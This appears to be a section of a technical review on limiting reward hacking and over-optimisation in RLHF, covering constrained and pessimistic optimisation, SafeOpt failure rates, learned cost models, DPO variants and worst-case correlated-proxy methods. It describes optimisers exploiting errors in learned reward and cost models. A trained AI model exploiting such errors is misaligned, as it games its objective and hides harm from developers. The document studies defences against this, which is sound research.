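The Seldonian test would work just as well with human judgements as with the learned cost. If raters checked 230 answers to fresh prompts and judged none harmful, the developer could say with 90% confidence that they would judge fewer than 1% of the policy's answers harmful. This bound would hold even if the cost model were wrong, but it would not account for the raters' own mistakes.

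### Posteriors over constraints

Other research infers the constraint from the behaviour of experts who already obey it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The algorithm finds the best policy without constraints and compares it with the expert's. If the expert avoids a place that this policy goes through, the algorithm marks the place as forbidden and repeats the process until the two policies match. Most methods assume that the reward is known, because many combinations of rewards and constraints could explain the same behaviour.

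A Bayesian version calculates how probable each constraint is. Suppose an expert loses 2 units of reward by taking a detour around a certain square. If the square were allowed, an expert who follows the standard soft-choice model would take the detour only 12% of the time. Starting from even odds, one detour raises the probability that the square is forbidden to 89%, and three raise it to 99.8%. If each detour lost only 0.2 units, three would raise it to just 92%. Squares that no expert would have a reason to cross keep their prior probability of being forbidden, no matter how many demonstrations there are. An optimiser with a different goal might well cross them, so poor data support is a problem here too.

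The two methods for this task that the survey lists as Bayesian, from 2019 and 2023, work with discrete states and actions. Later methods handle continuous states and actions, using variational inference (a way of approximating a posterior), confidence-aware estimation or preferences.

*Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) covers the whole sequence from demonstrations to posterior to constrained plan in robotics. It assumes that each demonstration is close to a local optimum, so that no small change would improve it without breaking a constraint. The method represents obstacles as boxes with unknown edges and computes every combination of edge positions consistent with the demonstrations. With a uniform prior, the posterior is uniform over those combinations. The robot then plans a path that is safe with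 at least a chosen probability, and updates the posterior if it bumps into something.

Their earlier method required a path to be safe under every possible constraint, which is a robust constraint over a 100% credible region. They report that no path meets this requirement in most realistic settings, because the possible obstacles together block every route.

In the first test, a simulated quadrotor had to learn seven parameters from one demonstration, six for an obstacle and one for its thrust limit. The planner, which maximised the probability of safety, broke an average of 0.54 constraints per run. A planner that sampled possible constraints and enforced as many as it could broke 1.30, and one that avoided only the obstacles known for certain broke 9.10. In a maze with 30 unknown parameters, a method that weighed cost against the probability of safety completed the task at an average cost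 of 1.28, compared with 6.29 for the planner that required guaranteed safety.

Chou and colleagues drew the true constraints for these comparisons from the posterior itself, so the posterior was correct by design. In a test with a robot arm, however, the model was wrong. The arm hit an obstacle that no demonstration had revealed, and no single box could explain all the data. This left the posterior empty, which triggered the software to add a second box. A Bradley–Terry posterior can't become empty in this way, because the model assigns some probability to every possible choice and so never rules out all its parameter values. The posterior can therefore narrow around a wrong answer without any visible sign of the error.

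Thirty parameters is also a small number compared with the 2,048 weights in the single layer that Liu, Lu and Sun fitted.

### How SafeOpt builds a safe set

Safe Bayesian optimisation, which engineers use to tune robots and medical devices, has the longest practical record of optimising inside uncertainty bounds. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt (2015), looks for the setting x with the best performance f(x). It should never try a setting whose performance is below a threshold h, since that could crash a robot or hurt a patient.

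SafeOpt models f as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. After each trial it updates the distribution, which gives a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every setting. The lower bound on performance is

ℓ(x) = μ(x) − κσ(x),

where κ is the tightening factor. The user also supplies a limit L on how fast performance can change between settings. Starting from a few settings known to be safe, SafeOpt adds a new setting x′ to the safe set if some setting x already in the set satisfies

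ℓ(x) − L · (distance from x to x′) ≥ h.

It then tries the most uncertain setting among those that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe set.

Suppose h = 0, L = 4, and a safe setting has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With κ = 2, the lower bound is 0.8 and every setting within 0.2 of it counts as safe. With κ = 10, the lower bound is 0 and the safe set cannot grow from that setting.

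The theory can require a κ that large. A version of the bound that a computer can evaluate is

κ = N + (R/√v) · √(ln det(I + G/v) + 2 ln(1/δ)),

where R limits the size of the noise, v is the noise variance that the model assumes (here below 1), and G lists the prior covariances between the settings tried so far. N is an upper limit on the norm of f, a number that is large for functions with tall or rapid swings. A function with a norm of 10 therefore needs a κ above 10.

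Users have two reasons to avoid this formula. Earlier versions were so conservative that they could prevent any exploration, and all versions require N, which nobody knows for an unknown function. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers cannot currently derive a reliable value for N from what they usually know about a system. Researchers have instead set κ to 2, 3 or 4. With κ = 2, a correct posterior puts 97.7% of its probability above μ − 2σ at any one setting. This is weaker than SafeOpt's guarantee, which has to hold for every setting and every step at once, and for a fixed function that need not resemble a draw from the prior.

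### How often the usual margin fails

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) measured the consequences. They generated 100 functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran each algorithm 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run. Performance in the table is the share of the possible gain above the safety threshold.

| Method | Runs that never started | Runs with an unsafe trial | Same, worst function | Final performance |
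|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, κ = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, κ from N = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, κ from N = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, κ from N = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

With κ = 2, the failure rate averaged about 4%, but more than a quarter of runs on one function were unsafe. The average is more misleading in the second row, where runs met their target failure rate of at most 1% on average even though the norm limit was four times too low and runs on one function failed 13% of the time. A developer who tested on a variety of functions and looked only at the average would have approved these settings.

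The correct limit removed the violations, but 30% of runs then never started. Even the proved formula fails if the prior is wrong in another way. When Fiedler and colleagues used a prior under which functions varied four times more slowly than they really did, 943 of 10,000 runs on the worst function included an unsafe trial.

These were easy conditions compared with training a chatbot. The functions had one input, each run had only 20 trials, and SafeOpt measured the true function after every trial, so it could correct its mistakes. A policy trained against a fixed cost model takes thousands of steps without these corrections.

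### Repairs and their assumptions

LoSBO, the last method in the table, is the repair that Fiedler and colleagues propose. It uses the Gaussian process only to decide which safe setting to try next. To decide what is safe, it takes the measured performance y at a setting, subtracts the largest possible noise E, and allows for the fastest possible decline:

y − E − L · (distance) ≥ h.

If E and L are valid limits, no trial can be unsafe, however wrong the posterior is. But in the experiments, L came from the steepest slope of the true function plus 10%, which a real user could not calculate. The method would be hard to apply to a language model, because a small change in wording can turn a harmless answer into a harmful one.

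Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm, and estimate the norm from data instead. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, ranks them by norm and discards some of the largest. N is the largest norm that remains, but it can't be lower than a neural network's estimate, and it never falls from one step to the next.

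In a test on 200 functions, this estimate was too low twice, although the settings allowed an error rate of 10%. On six simulated robots and vehicles, the algorithm improved the starting policy each time without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt often broke the threshold with a low guess for N, and with a high guess it mostly explored too little or stopped early. On a real pendulum with two parameters to tune, all 30 steps were safe.

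The guarantee assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this imposes a prior and essentially makes the setting Bayesian. The 200 test functions were random combinations of the same kind of building block as the functions used for the estimate, so the test gives limited evidence about other kinds of function.

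*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) presents a method that needs no assumption about the constraint function. It adjusts the uncertainty interval according to how earlier decisions turned out. The user must accept some unsafe trials, up to a chosen share such as 5%. That would be unacceptable for a drug trial with severe side effects, but a chatbot's harmful answers in training hurt nobody as long as no user sees them. The larger obstacle is that the method needs feedback on whether each trial was really unsafe, which a cost model cannot provide about its own errors.

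### Why small errors matter at the boundary

An optimiser under a limit on average cost tends to raise the average cost to that limit. Suppose a policy is below the limit and a more harmful policy would earn more reward. Using the second policy for a small enough fraction of prompts raises the average reward and keeps the average cost within the limit, so the first policy was not optimal. In Safe RLHF, the weight λ on the cost is zero at the optimum unless the average cost equals the limit C.

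Errors in the estimated cost matter more when the policy is close to the limit. If the error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.3, a policy with an estimated cost 1 below the limit has a 0.04% chance of exceeding it, compared with 50% for a policy estimated to be exactly at the limit. Tightening the limit by 1.645 standard deviations (κ = 1.645) reduces that 50% to 5%, but the optimiser will usually push the policy up to the tightened limit, so a developer should expect a failure rate near 5%.

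The errors are also unlikely to be symmetrical. The learned constraint admits some harmful policies whose cost it understates, and rejects some safe ones whose cost it overstates. If harmful answers tend to be more helpful to the user who asked for them, optimisation tends to favour the wrongly admitted policies. A correct posterior accounts for this effect, but a best-fitting cost model does not.

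Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, observed the effect in simulated robots that had to reach targets without hitting obstacles. They trained one set of policies with the true cost and others with costs learned from comparisons and safety labels. The table gives the true average cost after training.

| Task | Limit | Trained on true cost | Bradley–Terry cost | Bradley–Terry cost with a gap |
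|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 |

All three policies finished within about 5% of the limit with the true cost, but 20% to 35% above it with the ordinary learned cost.

Li and colleagues attribute the excess to rare disasters. A robot that hits one obstacle often goes on to hit others, so a few runs have enormous costs. The Bradley–Terry formula trains the model to rank those runs as worse, but hardly trains it to estimate how much worse. For example, suppose nine runs cost 10 each and one costs 150. The average is 24, above a limit of 20. A learned model that measures cost relative to the limit might give −2 to each safe run and 5 to the disaster. It would classify every run correctly, but its average would be −1.3, so the constraint would appear to be met. Its posterior could also be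 narrow, because more comparisons of the same kind would confirm the ranking without revealing the size of the disaster.

The repair adds a gap to the training loss, which pushes the scores of unsafe runs further above zero. In tests of different gaps on two tasks, a gap of 1 matched the true costs best, 0.1 barely helped and 2 made the policy too cautious. A developer without the true costs could not make that comparison, so the method also adjusts the gap during training, using fresh safety labels on the current policy's runs. Without the fresh labels, the true cost was 22.70 on Goal and 37.48 on Push, both over the limit.

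Overestimating the cost is easier to notice than underestimating it, because a developer would see the poor reward at once. Another method in the same experiments overestimated the cost, and its policy for Goal earned a reward of 5.78, compared with 23.50 for the policy trained on the true cost. When the cost is underestimated, the policy looks successful until someone measures the harm directly.

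The boundary effect depends on a conflict between reward and safety. In a small language-model test by Li and colleagues, the limit was 0 and ordinary reinforcement learning already gave an average learned cost of −0.57, so the limit did little to restrict the optimiser. Safe RLHF ended at −2.97, so the cost model would have had to understate that policy's average harm by about 3 for the policy to break the limit.

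## What a wider region costs, and other ways to limit exploitation

A wider credible region makes exploitation less likely, but it also rules out some safe and useful policies. If the region is wide enough, no policy satisfies the constraints. Staying close to the reference policy and collecting new labels can each deal with errors that lie outside the region, but both have drawbacks.

### Lost reward and impossible constraints

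Take the linear case again, with ten features that are independent standard normal variables in the reference policy's answers. The developer knows that the reference policy's average cost is −1, and the limit is 0. Raising the average of the first feature by one unit adds 1 to the reward and an estimated 0.2 to the cost. The other nine features don't affect the reward, and their estimated cost weights are zero. The ten cost weights are independent under the posterior, each with a standard deviation of 0.1.

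Shifting the other nine features would add uncertainty and earn nothing, so the best policy shifts only the first, by some amount x. The tightened constraint is then

−1 + 0.2x + 0.1κx ≤ 0, which gives x ≤ 1 / (0.2 + 0.1κ).

| Requirement | κ | Best feasible gain in reward | KL divergence used (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint at the posterior mean | 0 | 5.00 | 12.5 |
| 95% chance constraint | 1.645 | 2.74 | 3.8 |
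| 95% ellipsoid, 10 parameters | 4.28 | 1.59 | 1.3 |
| 95% ellipsoid, 1,000 parameters | 32.8 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

Raising κ from 1.645 to 4.28 gives up 42% of the gain in exchange for far more certainty than the chance constraint's 95%. Smaller sets like those of Petrik and Russell avoid some of this loss. More data also helps, but a developer using the ellipsoid would need about 6.8 times as many comparisons to allow the same policy as the chance constraint.

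The problem becomes infeasible if the reference policy's own cost is uncertain enough. Suppose that cost has a standard deviation of 0.3. This adds an eleventh parameter, which raises the ellipsoid's κ to 4.44, and the reference policy's tightened cost is −1 + 4.44 × 0.3 = 0.33, which is over the limit. Every other policy fails too, because for any κ above 3.89 the ellipsoid contains parameter values under which the features have no effect on cost and every policy is over the limit. The chance constraint still allows a gain of 2.02. A developer who keeps the ellipsoid has to release nothing, raise the limit or collect more data.

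Pessimism about the reward can fail more mildly, by making the optimiser return the reference policy unchanged. Suppose the cost is no longer a concern and the ten reward weights are uncertain instead, again with standard deviations of 0.1. In the best direction, the estimated reward rises by 0.3 per unit of shift. If the developer measures rewards relative to the reference policy, the pessimistic gain per unit is 0.3 − 0.1κ. This is positive at κ = 1.645, so the optimiser uses its whole KL budget. It is negative for any κ above 3, so the optimiser keeps the reference policy. With a budget of 10 nats, an optimiser using the ellipsoid would forgo an expected gain of 1.34 from a policy that is 99.9% likely, under the posterior, to be better than the reference policy.

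Whether that caution is excessive depends on how the developer got the estimate. If all ten true weights were zero, noise alone would typically produce a maximum-likelihood slope of 0.31 in whichever direction looked best. An ordinary reward model, unlike a correct posterior mean, does not correct for this, so the developer would be right to use the wide ellipsoid to reject its estimate of 0.3.

### When the plain estimate fails

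*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that a pessimistic optimiser can succeed where one that maximises the best-fitting reward fails, no matter how much data is available. Its example has four possible answers and two features that matter, with true weights of −1 and 0.1.

| Answer | Has first feature | Has second feature | True reward |
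|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| B | yes | no | −1 |
| C | no | no | 0 |
| D | no | yes | 0.1 |

The data contain many comparisons of A with B, which reveal the weight of the second feature, but only one comparison of B with C, which bears on the first. Under Bradley–Terry, the worse answer B wins that one comparison 27% of the time. The best fit then gives the first feature a positive weight, and the optimiser picks A or B, which are at least 1 point worse than D. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.27, and further comparisons of A with B do nothing to reduce it. (The theorem states a looser figure of 0.1.)

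The pessimistic version builds a confidence ellipsoid around the best fit and ranks policies by their lowest reward within it. A single comparison leaves the first feature's weight very uncertain, so A and B get low scores. The optimiser then chooses between C and D, and its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

This example favours pessimism because the poorly tested feature happens to be bad. If its true weight were +1, A would be the best answer, with a reward of 1.1. The pessimistic optimiser would still pick D and lose 1 point every time, while the plain one would lose 1 point only in the 27% of cases where the vote was wrong. A developer who considered the two weights equally likely would expect to lose 0.5 points on average with pessimism and 0.27 without it.

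### What the regret bound charges

The general theorem has a short proof. Let L(π) be a policy's estimated reward minus κσ(π), where σ(π) is the uncertainty in its average reward, and suppose the true parameters lie in the region. The optimiser returns the policy π̂ with the highest L. For any other policy π,

true reward of π ≤ L(π) + 2κσ(π) ≤ L(π̂) + 2κσ(π) ≤ true reward of π̂ + 2κσ(π).

A pessimistic optimiser therefore loses at most 2κσ(π) relative to π. This bound depends on the uncertainty about the policy the developer hopes to find, not on the uncertainty about the bad policies an unprotected optimiser might exploit, so the data need to support only one good policy.

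If the developer measures rewards relative to the reference policy, σ is zero for that policy, so the optimiser's choice is never worse than the reference policy as long as the region contains the true reward. In the ten-feature example, the policy with an expected gain of 1.34 has a σ of 0.45. The bound on the loss is 1.5 with κ = 1.645 and 3.8 with κ = 4.28. Both bounds exceed the expected gain, so neither guarantees that the optimiser will achieve any of that gain.

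Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on their rate by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same data support. But their constants are large. The ellipsoid's width includes a factor that grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards, because a comparison that almost always goes the same way carries little information. If rewards can differ by 4, that factor is about 57. The proof also needs the reward to be linear in fixed features. For a nonlinear reward, their error bound contains a term that remains however much data there is.

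### Pessimism without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy without a separate reward model. In the exact solution to the KL-penalised problem, an answer's reward equals β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant for the prompt. DPO substitutes this expression for the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. The reward is therefore implicit in the policy, and there is no separate reward from which to subtract a margin.

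Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO had guarantees only if the developer knew, at least approximately, the probability with which each answer entered the dataset. Developers often don't know this. UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, includes answers from GPT-4 and other models whose probabilities are not public. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, remove this requirement with a method called PEPO:

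1. Split the comparisons into L separate parts.
2. Train one policy on each part with a slightly cautious form of DPO.
3. Give each answer a weight equal to the lowest probability that any of the L policies assigns to it, after a correction for each policy's overall scale, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.

If three policies give an answer probabilities of 20%, 10% and 2%, its weight before rescaling is the lowest of these, 2%. An answer becomes likely only if all the policies favour it.

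The guarantee depends on data support for the desired policy π*, which the paper measures for each prompt by

C* = sum over answers y of π*(y)² / π_data(y),

where π_data is the distribution that produced the answers in the dataset. If π* always gives an answer that makes up half of the data, C* is 2. The corresponding guarantee for ordinary DPO uses the largest such value for any policy. A single answer with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in the data pushes that value to a million, even if no sensible policy would give the answer.

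The theorem covers only finite lists of prompts and answers, with no generalisation between them. The amount of data it requires grows with the square of the number of possible answers, so the guarantee has no practical value for a language model. It also requires an impractical number of policies. With ten prompts, ten answers to each and 95% confidence, the number of policies, L, must be at least 35, whereas the experiments mostly used two or three. Adding policies does not always help, because each one then gets a smaller share of the data.

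The experimental results are still encouraging. Barla and colleagues trained several models on UltraFeedback and had a language model compare their answers with those of the initial model. DPO's win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then fell substantially, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons at its best point, and two earlier pessimistic methods won 70.7% and 69.7% at theirs. These runs combined the policies one token at a time, which is faster than the procedure in the theorem but only approximates it. Since the L policies learn from the same raters, they will all learn any bias the raters share.

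### Every reward correlated with the proxy

A posterior is one way to decide which reward functions to guard against. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use another. They assume that, over the reference policy's behaviour, the true reward has a correlation r with the proxy reward given to the optimiser. They then train a policy to do well under the worst-case reward function with that correlation.

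The worst case has an exact formula. Scale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Let w be the factor by which the new policy multiplies an answer's probability, let p be the new policy's average proxy reward, and let χ² be the average of (w − 1)² over the reference policy's answers. The true reward can be written as r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy and has variance 1. Similarly, w − 1 equals p times the proxy plus an uncorrelated part of size √(χ² − p²). In the worst case the two leftover parts point in exactly opposite directions, so the average true reward is

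r · p − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − p²).

This formula also subtracts a margin from an estimate, but the margin grows much faster than the σ√(2K) bound. If the proxy is normally distributed and the policy raises it by two standard deviations, which takes 2 nats, the formula gives −1.3 even for r = 0.9. The square-root bound grows more slowly because it assumes that large errors are rare. The correlation fixes only the variance of the errors, so in the worst case all the error can fall on a few answers that the policy has made common.

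That helps when such errors exist. The reward model in the earlier example overrated a one-in-a-million answer by 100 and made no other errors. If true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, r is 0.995. For a policy that always gives the overrated answer, r · p and the margin are both 99, so the margin cancels the whole false gain. The set of correlated rewards also doesn't rely on Bradley–Terry or on disagreement between models, so it can include errors that every likely parameter value shares.

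The experiments covered traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a grid world in which an agent waters tomatoes, and a language model. Each paired a flawed proxy with a hidden true reward. In the language-model task, the proxy came from a 70-million-parameter model and the true reward from one with 8 billion. The baseline, ORPO, is an earlier method that subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy. In the table, the reference policy would score 0 in every column except r.

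| Task | r | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 0.4 | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 0.4 | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The max-min method had a better worst case than ORPO in all five tasks, but it earned less true reward in three of them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the max-min method, because ORPO's settings came from a search that used the true reward. Still, every worst case for the max-min method is negative, so the formula doesn't guarantee that any of these policies beats the reference policy, and keeping the reference policy unchanged would have scored better on the method's own objective.

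A second version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, its worst cases were 0.20 and 0.65, which guarantee an improvement if that assumption holds. It doesn't hold in these tasks, because the true rewards depend on commuting time and political cost, which the proxies leave out. With the true rewards' features, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

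### Where the correlation would come from

The max-min policy's performance depends heavily on r. In the traffic task, the reference policy's unscaled true reward was −1,004. The max-min policy scored −750 with r = 0.3 and −733 with r = 0.4, but did worse than the reference policy with each of the other seven values tested. In the glucose task, every value up to 0.6 gave a policy worse than the reference policy. A low r should make the policy more cautious and keep it near its starting point, so these failures probably come from the training procedure and not from the formula. One weak point is the network that estimates w, which Liu and colleagues suspect can miss rare behaviour outside the reference policy's range, where the correlation places no limit on the true reward.

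They chose r by searching for the best worst-case score, and acknowledge that no principled method exists. They suggest, among other options, measuring the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. If 100 measurements gave a correlation of 0.5, the standard 95% interval would run from 0.34 to 0.63. With 1,000 measurements it would run from 0.45 to 0.55. This requires far less outside data than Afrin and Shihab's certificate, but it can easily miss rare errors. In the example of the rare overrated answer, 1,000 samples would have a 99.9% chance of missing that answer. If they did, the measured correlation would be 1 and the margin would be zero, leaving the developer with no protection against the error.

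### Penalties on leaving the reference policy

A divergence penalty requires less of the developer than either kind of set. It lowers the score of unusual answers whether or not the reward models disagree about them, so it can limit exploitation of errors that the models share far from the data. A narrow credible region misses these errors. Zhu and colleagues describe such penalties as a practical form of pessimism for neural networks. But a penalty does nothing about errors on answers that the reference policy already gives often, such as answers in a common style that all the reward models overrate.

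KL divergence also charges for harmless changes. A policy that switched from American to British spelling could use many nats without becoming better or worse. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to charge only for changes that matter. Their reward model passes each answer through an information bottleneck, a compressed representation trained to keep what predicts the raters' choice and discard the rest. If h is an answer's representation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of h for the reference policy's answers, the penalty is

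γ · √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts how many standard deviations an answer lies from the reference policy's typical answers.

They show that under a linear reward this penalty is equivalent to pessimism over a confidence ellipsoid. The ellipsoid's shape depends on the covariance of the feature differences between compared answers. If both answers in each comparison are independent draws from the reference policy, that covariance is 2Σ. The comparisons then provide little information about the reward in directions where the reference policy's answers vary little, so distance from typical answers and uncertainty about the reward are the same up to a constant.

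The equivalence is looser in practice. The experiments used comparisons from Anthropic's public datasets, not from the reference policies. The proof equates the worst case taken separately for each answer with the worst case for the policy's average, although the first is generally more cautious. The multiplier γ was tuned, so it doesn't correspond to any stated confidence level.

Miao and colleagues compared the new penalty with a KL penalty on the same reward model, using Llama 2 as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge. On prompts about helpfulness, the new penalty won 57% of comparisons and lost 13%. Its advantage was smaller on prompts about harmlessness, where it won 30% and lost 24%. The new penalty seems to leave more room for useful changes. The whole method also beat worst-case ensembles, but those apparently ran without a KL penalty, which Coste and colleagues had found necessary to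 prevent over-optimisation in reinforcement learning.

The weakness is that the representation may map a harmful answer in a strange style to the same point as an ordinary answer, in which case both get the same penalty. A KL term would still penalise the strange style, because it depends on the answers' probabilities.

### Labelling the optimised policy's answers

All the methods so far use a fixed set of labels. A developer can instead pause optimisation, ask raters to judge the current policy's answers and refit the reward or cost model. The new labels are informative because they cover the kind of answers the policy has moved towards.

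In the ten-feature example, the average reward of a policy that uses 10 nats has a standard deviation of 0.45. If raters compare 100 of its answers with the reference policy's and find them about equally good, the standard deviation falls to about 0.18. If they instead make 100 more comparisons between pairs of the reference policy's own answers, it falls only to 0.37, because those pairs differ much less in the direction that separates the two policies. Since the loss from pessimism is proportional to this standard deviation, well-chosen comparisons also reduce that loss for a given κ.

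The developer could go further and choose the most informative pairs to label. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing answers whose difference in reward is most uncertain given the data so far. That works for errors that are possible under the posterior. A random sample of the policy's answers is safer for errors that the posterior rules out, because optimisation makes the errors it exploits common in those answers. If the trained policy uses an overrated style in 5% of its answers, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one example, however rare the style was under the reference policy.

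New labels can therefore expose an error that every model in an ensemble shares and that no likely parameter value corrects. They can also reduce the harm from some kinds of misspecification. For example, if quality stops rising with length but the reward model is linear, refitting the model to the policy's long answers gives a better slope at the lengths the policy now uses. On two tasks in Li and colleagues' simulated robot experiments, the policy met the cost limit with fresh safety labels and exceeded it without them.

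Collecting new labels and refitting the reward model requires more rating work in every round, and the optimiser may find a new error after each refit. Barla and colleagues note that generating new answers during learning is another way to get a guarantee that depends on support for a single policy, but it takes more resources than plain DPO. New labels also repeat the raters' mistakes, such as a preference for confident wrong answers.
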